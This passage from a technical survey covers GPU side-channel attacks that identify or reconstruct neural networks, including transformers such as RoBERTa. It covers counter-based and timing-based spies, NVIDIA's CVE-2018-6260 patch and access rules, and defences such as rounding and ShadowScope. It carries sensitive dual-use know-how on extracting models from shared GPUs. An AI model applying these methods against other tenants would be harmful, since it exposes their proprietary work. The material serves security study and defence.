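Three features were enough for this accuracy: the total time in a kernel that compares values, the average time per call of a batch-normalisation kernel, and the total time in a convolution kernel. Repeated runs of the same network gave nearly identical profiles, so a few features can separate many networks. If each feature had only four clearly separate levels, three features could distinguish 4³ = 64 networks. One training profile per network also worked as well as 38 for most classifiers. The test therefore shows that the 36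 networks have different profiles, but not how the method would respond to a network outside the set.

The attack also worked after some changes to the victim. The random forest remained at 100% when the victims had been trained on other images and had 10 output categories instead of 1,000. It also remained at 100% when the researchers pruned each network by removing the least important half of its weights. But PyTorch runs the same kernels with zeros in place of the pruned weights, so this result doesn't apply to software that skips them.

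Changing the GPU lowered accuracy more. When the training profiles came from a Quadro RTX 8000 and the victim ran on a Tesla T4, the random forest's accuracy fell to 41.7%. Naive Bayes identified the exact network 72.2% of the time and its family 97.2% of the time. Knowing just the family is useful to an attacker who wants to fool the network, given the 43% success of the ResNet substitutes.

The same researchers also replaced PyTorch with a copy that had its built-in profiler switched on. The resulting log contained the layer settings, and a short program converted it back into code for all the networks. This method requires the ability to replace the victim's software, and an attacker with that access has little need for a side channel.

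### Profiles of transformers

An expanded version of the work, *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026), adds transformers, including language models. It covers 90 architectures in PyTorch and TensorFlow, counting twice the 24 designs that appear in both. These include BERT, GPT and Gemma, but the main accuracy test used 60 PyTorch networks, of which only four were language models (two versions each of RoBERTa and XLM) and five were vision transformers. The random forest again identified every test profile. This is good evidence that profiles can distinguish transformers from image networks, but a weak test of whether they can distinguish many similar language models.

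A spy can have difficulty counting a transformer's identical blocks, but total kernel call counts avoid this problem. In a RoBERTa profile that Anwar and colleagues print, one matrix-multiplication kernel ran 720 times in ten inferences and another ran 240 times, which is 72 and 24 calls per inference. If every block makes the same calls, the number of blocks must divide both 72 and 24, so it is at most 24. The version they profiled, with about 355 million weights, does have 24 blocks. Smaller divisors such as 12 would also fit the counts, but an attacker could use the running times to choose among the candidates.

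This may also explain which features worked best. Two of the top three were the total time and the average time per call of the same matrix-multiplication kernel, and dividing the total by the average gives the number of calls. The top three differ from EZClone's, so the smallest sufficient set depends on which networks the attacker wants to tell apart.

The choice of framework matters at least as much as the GPU, because PyTorch and TensorFlow use largely different kernels for the same network. After training on PyTorch profiles, naive Bayes, the best classifier in this test, identified 58.2% of TensorFlow networks. Adding TensorFlow profiles to the training data restored the random forest's accuracy to 100%, so an attacker can avoid this problem by profiling the victim's framework in advance.

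Other work looks for transformers in different signals. *Energon* (2025), for example, uses a GPU's power consumption and temperature.

### When a compiler merges layers

DeepSniffer allows a layer to use several kernels, but has no good way to handle the merged kernels that some compilers produce. *TVM* (2018), a paper on one of these compilers, describes merging operations so that intermediate results aren't stored in memory. *DNNFusion* (2021) reports that TensorFlow Lite, MNN and PyTorch Mobile also merge operations.

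The digit network from the first section shows the effect. We assume that a ReLU follows its convolution, that each value takes four bytes, and that all data passes through main memory.

| Kernels | Bytes read | Bytes written |
|---|---|---|
| **Without merging** | | |
| Convolution | 3,968 | 18,432 |
| ReLU | 18,432 | 18,432 |
| Max pooling | 18,432 | 4,608 |
| **With merging** | | |
| Convolution and ReLU | 3,968 | 18,432 |
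| Max pooling | 18,432 | 4,608 |

The merged kernel has the same memory traffic as the convolution alone, because the ReLU works on values that haven't left the processor. The attacker loses both the boundary between the two layers and the ReLU record that DeepSniffer needs for its size estimates. The convolution's write volume still reveals the output size in this example, so an attacker who knows about the merging can recover part of the lost information.

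A more basic problem is that CTC assigns at most one label to each kernel, so it can't produce a list with more layers than kernels. In the example, two kernels would have to produce three layers, so the correct list has a probability of zero and its training loss, −log 0, is infinite.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, developed a two-phase method for networks compiled with TVM. In the first phase, a recurrent network with attention (a mechanism that lets it weigh different parts of the trace) learns how the compiler merges operations and predicts which operations the trace contains. In the second phase, another model learns how operations and layers follow one another and outputs the layer sequence. They also changed how the sequences are encoded, because earlier methods failed to converge when trained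 on compiled networks. CTC's limit on output length is a likely reason for that failure.

Sun and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier extraction techniques and is the first to recover both convolutional and recurrent networks through side channels. Those techniques were designed for unmerged kernels, so outperforming them on compiled networks is fairly easy. It matters more that merging follows rules an attacker can learn. Hu and colleagues had suggested compiling with TVM as a possible defence, but this result makes ordinary compilation a weaker defence than they hoped. Deliberate obfuscation differs because a defender can vary the merging, as in *NeurObfuscator* (2021), or insert useless computation. In tests reported in *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs* (O'Brien Weiss, 2023), inserting useless computation reduced EZClone's success.

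### What a spy could use

CTC is probably the most useful of these ideas for a spy that can read only its own counters. The spy's readings often mix neighbouring layers, which makes them hard to label one by one, and CTC does not need a label for each reading. Its output still cannot be longer than its input, so the spy would need at least 514 readings of a forward pass to list all 514 layers of ResNet-152. This is another reason for an attacker to slow the victim down. The two-phase approach could help when there are fewer readings than layers, since it was designed for measurements that combine several operations, but no one appears to have tested it on a spy's counters.

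Edit distance can also score any decoder that outputs a sequence, and would make attacks easier to compare than a phrase such as "high precision". DeepSniffer's low error rates don't carry over to a spy's measurements. Its noise test doesn't either, because random changes to complete records don't imitate kernels that the spy misses or mixes together.

The estimates of layer size and connections depend even more on having a separate record for each kernel. A spy may never get a reading of a ReLU alone, and it has no memory addresses to trace a shortcut connection.

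A spy doesn't need boundaries to recognise a known network from totals. It could add up its counters over a whole training iteration and compare the result with known designs. But it would lack kernel names and call counts, which are a large part of what makes a profile distinctive. In EZClone, the random forest's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% when all the kernel and software-call data were removed, leaving only clock speeds, temperature and power. This was still far above chance for 36 networks. However, the same classifier scored 100% on its training data, which suggests that it had partly learned the conditions of particular runs, and those would differ on a victim's machine.

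## Restricting access to the counters, and what attackers have used since

A spy can use performance counters only if the driver lets ordinary users read them, as NVIDIA's driver did in 2018. Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA and sent a draft of their paper to the security teams at AMD and Intel. They understood that NVIDIA would publish a patch letting administrators block ordinary users' access to the counters.

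In November 2018, NVIDIA responded with a public notice, rated the leak 2.2 out of 10 (low severity), and promised a new driver. The fix arrived with NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2019), dated 22 February, which lists the leak as CVE-2018-6260, its number in the public register of security flaws. The seven other flaws in the bulletin scored from 6.5 to 8.8 and affected only Windows drivers, while the counter leak also affected Linux.

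The official description, repeated in the US government vulnerability database's entry *CVE-2018-6260 Detail*, mentions only performance counters. The researchers had also identified websites on an NVIDIA card through an interface that reports free GPU memory, and they confirmed that AMD cards offer a similar one. Restricting the counters does not block access to that interface.

### Why the leak got a low score

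The score comes from a standard formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For a flaw like this one, which exposes information but doesn't let the attacker change or disable anything, the formula is

score = 6.42 × C + 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,

rounded up to one decimal place. C measures how much information the attacker gets, and the other four factors measure how easy the attack is.

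| Factor | NVIDIA's rating | Value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: information exposed | Low | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| AV: where the attacker has to be | On the same machine | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| AC: difficulty of the attack | High | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| PR: rights the attacker needs | Low | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| UI: action by another person | Required | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The first part of the formula gives 1.41 and the second 0.76. Their sum is 2.18, which rounds up to 2.2.

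One could dispute two of these ratings. The victim has to run a program, but doesn't have to do anything for the attacker's benefit, so "required" seems too strict for the last factor. The low rating for exposed information fits the CVSS definition, because the attacker can't choose what leaks, but the formula doesn't account for how valuable the leaked information is to its owner. Giving both factors their highest values would raise the score to 4.7, which is still medium. The attack needs an account on the victim's machine and a lot of preparation, so NVIDIA reasonably treated it as less urgent than the other flaws.

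NVIDIA also notes that its ratings reflect an average over many kinds of installed systems. On a desktop computer with one user, there may be nobody to spy on. The risk is higher than average on a server where several companies or research groups train networks on the same GPU.

### The patch and the new default

NVIDIA fixed several branches of its driver at once. For a product with more than one branch, the table lists the first fixed version in each branch.

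| Product | Operating system | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| GeForce | Windows | 419.17 |
| Tesla | Windows | 418.96, 412.29 |
| GeForce, Quadro and NVS | Linux, FreeBSD, Solaris | 418.43, 410.104, 390.116 |
| Tesla | Linux | 418.39, 410.104, 396.82, 390.116, 384.183 |

The 2018 accuracy figures came from a GeForce card with driver 384.11. NVIDIA released a fix for that driver branch only for Tesla cards, so the owner of a similar desktop had to move to a newer branch to get the fix.

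Installing the new driver did not always restrict access to the counters. NVIDIA told users that this flaw, unlike the others, required further action after the update, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Patches Eight Security Vulnerabilities Across Most Product Lines* repeated the warning. The update added a setting that let administrators restrict access, but some versions left the counters open by default. For example, according to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software R390 for Microsoft Windows Server Release Notes*, Linux virtual machines did not restrict the counters by default. If an administrator updated the driver on such a machine without changing the setting, the 2018 spy could still have read the counters.

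NVIDIA's drivers now restrict access to the counters by default. On Linux, according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, they limit access to root (the administrator account) and users with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a system right that includes many of an administrator's powers. On Windows, according to NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*, they limit it to administrators. An administrator can reopen the counters to everyone on either system.

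### Who can read the counters now

CAP_SYS_ADMIN grants much more power than profiling requires. To let one developer use a profiler, an administrator had to either give that person broad control of the machine or open the counters to everyone. On Linux, NVIDIA drivers since R565 have also accepted CAP_PERFMON, a privilege reserved for performance monitoring, and since R610 an administrator can grant access to chosen users or groups.

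| Where the program runs | Who can read counters by default | How others can get access |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Administrators and users with one of the two system rights | An administrator opens the counters to everyone or, since R610, to chosen users or groups |
| Windows | Administrators | An administrator opens them to everyone |
| Container on Linux | No one inside the container | An administrator opens them on the host or starts the container with extra rights |
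| NVIDIA's platforms for cars and embedded devices | No one | A developer enables profiling in the device's configuration and works as root |

Cloud customers often run their programs in containers, which keep programs separate from one another while sharing the host's operating system. The host's administrator decides whether to allow access to the counters, so a customer who controls only what happens inside an ordinary container doesn't get access to them.

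R610 also divides access into three permissions. The narrowest lets users profile their own context (their own program's work on the GPU). The second adds device-wide readings, and the third allows device-wide hardware tracing.

The first permission reveals only the user's own activity, but that was enough for the 2018 spy, which inferred the victim's activity from changes in its own counts. The three permissions address a different risk, that a user could read another user's counts directly. Letting administrators choose who gets access is more useful against the leak described here. They can't limit that access to one GPU, such as a card that nobody else uses, because each permission applies to every GPU the user can already reach.

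The older setting remains alongside the new permissions, but NVIDIA plans to remove it in a future release. If an administrator has used the older setting to open the counters to everyone, all users keep full access regardless of the new permissions.

With CUDA 10.2, NVIDIA again allowed ordinary desktop users to trace their programs but kept events and metrics restricted. Tracing shows when each operation starts and ends, so developers can find slow kernels without special rights.

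### Slower or less precise readings

Administrators have good reasons to reopen the counters. A research cluster may have hundreds of users who need to speed up their code, and cloud customers want to get the most from expensive hardware. *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a guide by Kambli last updated in March 2026, explains the change to customers of the cloud provider Crusoe. Reopening the counters causes little harm on a machine used by only one team, but on a server shared by competing groups it lets every account read them again, as in 2018. The people who most need a profiler are often those training neural networks on the same GPUs.

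Naghibijouybari and colleagues wrote that removing the counters and the memory interface could stop their attacks completely, but that legitimate programs need both for tuning. They therefore proposed limiting how often a program can take a reading or how precise each reading is.

The researchers tested both defences on the memory interface, with a spy trying to tell which of 50 websites a browser was loading. Without limits, the spy could check the free memory about 16,000 times a second. They retrained the classifier with each defence in place, so the results account for an attacker who adapts.

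| Limit | Classifier's precision |
|---|---|
| Two queries per second | About 40% |
| Sizes rounded up to multiples of 8,192 KB | About 7% |
| Sizes rounded up to multiples of 4,096 KB, with a limited query rate | Almost 4% |
| Random guess, for comparison | 2% |

Rounding the reported amount of free memory worked much better than slowing the queries. The smallest and most common allocations were 128 KB, so many individual allocations did not change a figure rounded in steps of 8,192 KB. A spy limited to slower queries also misses individual allocations, but still learns exactly how much memory is free at each query.

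A second test used a covert channel to estimate roughly how much information gets through. One program sent a 1 by allocating memory and a 0 by doing nothing, while another watched the free memory. The channel carried about 4,000 bits per second with no limit on queries, 910 with a limit of 1,000 queries per second, 98 with a limit of 100, and 2 with a limit of 2. Under these limits, each query delivered about one bit. Identifying one of 50 equally likely websites takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, so even two queries per second can reveal a lot about a page within a few seconds.

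The researchers believed that similar limits would work for performance counters, but didn't test them. The results may not carry over. The memory interface reports how much memory is free at one moment, so a spy that queries too slowly misses memory that the victim allocated and released between queries. A counter adds up events, so a slow spy still gets all of them, merged into one total.

Limiting how often the counters can be read would probably stop some attacks on layer structure but not others. If a training iteration takes half a second and the attacker gets two readings per second, each reading covers a whole iteration, so the attacker can't recover the order of the layers. But the total may still be enough to recognise a published network.

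If the driver rounded every count up to a multiple of 1,024, the two layers in the earlier invented example, with 256 and 768 misses, would look the same. But a programmer who had cut the misses from 768 to 256 would also see no improvement. Rounding would still leak information to an attacker who observed thousands of training iterations. Counts vary slightly between iterations, so a layer that usually causes just under 1,024 misses will sometimes exceed that number, and the attacker can learn part of what the rounding was supposed to hide from how often this happens.

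NVIDIA restricted who can read the counters but left the readings unchanged. This suits developers better than rounding the readings would, because those with access still get exact figures. However, the restriction gives no protection against anyone who gains access, whereas rounding would still have made the readings less useful to them.

### Counters inside virtual machines

By default, the driver lets only administrators of the operating system read the counters. Cloud customers often rent a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. They are usually its administrators, so the default doesn't stop them from reading the counters. Whether this puts other customers at risk depends on how the virtual machine gets its GPU.

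A cloud operator can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which is called pass-through, or share it among several using NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU). NVIDIA states in the release notes for the R390 driver that the counters are visible to virtual machines with pass-through but not to those with a virtual GPU. This is fortunate, because a customer could read the counters only on a GPU that no other virtual machine was using.

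Liu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that virtual machines typically cannot read the counters, whereas the 2020 attack assumes that they can. Each view is right for some cloud arrangements. NVIDIA's notes support Liu and colleagues in the case that worries cloud customers most, where two customers' virtual machines share one card.

The assumption behind the 2020 attack is more plausible when the spy and the victim share a virtual machine. For example, a company might rent one machine with pass-through and run several clients' programs on it. In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues described sharing through pass-through as the usual cloud arrangement. The driver's ordinary rules apply inside such a machine, so the spy can read the counters only if the company has opened them or given the spy administrator rights. The threat then comes from another client of that company rather than from a stranger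 elsewhere in the cloud.

Profiling on virtual GPUs has changed since the 2019 patch. According to NVIDIA's *Special Configurations*, CUPTI now supports it if someone enables it for each virtual machine that needs it, although the older event and metric functions don't work there. However, NVIDIA reports that its CUDA profilers have been unable to collect hardware metrics on virtual GPUs since release 15.2 of the virtual GPU software, and it still listed the problem as open in April 2026.

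NVIDIA presents this as a fault to be fixed, not a security measure, so operators shouldn't count on it to isolate customers from each other. Once NVIDIA fixes it, the decision to enable profiling for a virtual machine will matter much more.

### What attackers measure instead

Restricting access to the counters left the underlying side channel in place. Programs on a shared GPU still compete for hardware or take turns using it, so an attacker who can't read the counters can look for other signs of the victim's activity.

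*Veiled Pathways* (2024) used utilisation figures, which show how busy parts of the GPU are. Ordinary users can read these figures. *NVBleed* studied NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same machine, and exploited both the link's own counters and the delays caused by other traffic on it. Neither NVLink method requires administrator rights, because any program can time its own transfers and the driver patch had left the link counters open to ordinary users.

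The most relevant successor for neural networks measures only time. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) showed that a spy can recognise a network from the length of its turns under time slicing. The paper lists as an advantage over earlier attacks that it does not need "privileged access to performance counters". In 2018 any user had that access, but NVIDIA's restriction has since made it privileged.

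The researchers first measured how long a turn can last. On an RTX 3080, kernels shorter than about 2.1 ms took the same time whether or not another program was running, while longer ones took about 2 ms more when one was. They concluded that the GPU interrupts a program after roughly 2 ms, which agrees with the turn length Gilman and Walls found on the RTX 3090.

Their spy runs an empty loop that takes 2.5 ms, slightly longer than one turn. The GPU interrupts it after about 2.1 ms, gives the victim a turn, and then lets the spy finish. The total time is therefore

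total time ≈ 2.5 ms + victim's turn + 0.2 ms,

where the last term is the overhead of the measurement. If the spy measures 3.2 ms, the victim's turn lasted about 0.5 ms. A victim with a lot of work can use its full turn, while one with a short kernel gives up the GPU sooner. Repeating the measurement produces a series of turn lengths that follows the victim's work.

The pattern of readings differs between networks. VGG-13 produced many readings around 4.5 ms, which correspond to turns of about 1.8 ms. The same network with batch normalisation also produced readings between 3.0 and 4.0 ms, which correspond to turns of 0.3 to 1.3 ms. Short normalisation kernels between the longer convolutions would explain the extra readings.

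Kim and colleagues trained an LSTM on such traces from 20 image networks in PyTorch: eight from the VGG family, eight from the ResNet family and four versions of ShuffleNet V2. They tested it on three generations of GPU: an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090. The drivers were released between 2021 and 2025, all after NVIDIA's patch. The average F-measure was 94.4%.

| Condition | Average F-measure |
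|---|---|
| Victim trains on the same images as in the attacker's preparation | 94.8% |
| Victim trains on different images | 94.0% |
| Fixed number of other programs on the GPU | 85.9% |
| Changing number of other programs, worst case | 50.2% |

Changing the images made almost no difference, as expected if the pattern comes from the network's structure. Other programs had a much larger effect. When their number varied, the classifier's accuracy was just over 50% in the worst case, compared with 5% for a random guess among 20 networks. A busy cloud GPU, with programs starting and stopping, would probably resemble this case more than the quiet test machine.

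The attack also recovers less than the 2020 experiment aimed to. Its classifier picks from a fixed set of whole networks, so it can tell VGG-13 from VGG-16 but can't list the layers of an unpublished design. A single duration per turn contains less information than a set of counters. Kim and colleagues describe their contribution as exposing a new source of leakage, not as building a more powerful attack.

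Still, this leak will be hard to close. The spy's loop uses no memory and hardly any of the GPU's arithmetic units, so dividing the caches between users wouldn't affect it. Reducing the clock's precision would help only if the reduction were large, because the turns differ by tenths of a millisecond and the spy's timer has a resolution of half a microsecond. Running both programs under MPS stops the attack on neural networks, since CUDA programs no longer take turns, but it brings back the direct contention that the 2018 spy exploited. Browsers remain exposed even under MPS, because graphics programs still take turns with CUDA programs. In a test with 200 websites, the attack identified the right one 93.6% of the time with MPS enabled and 92.1% without it.

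### Using the counters for defence

A machine's owner can also use side-channel signals such as counter readings to detect attacks. *ShadowScope* (2025) records how a trusted kernel normally behaves and compares later runs with that record. If an attacker changes what the kernel does, for example by corrupting its memory, the readings should change too. Restricting ordinary users' access to the counters doesn't prevent this, because the person protecting the machine usually has administrator rights.

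The main difficulty, which the attackers also faced, is that other programs on the GPU change the readings, so a harmless program could look like an attack. *ShadowScope* addresses this by dividing the record of each kernel into short, repeatable pieces, which are easier to match under changing conditions than one long trace. A proposed version with checks built into the GPU hardware slowed programs down by 4.6% on average.
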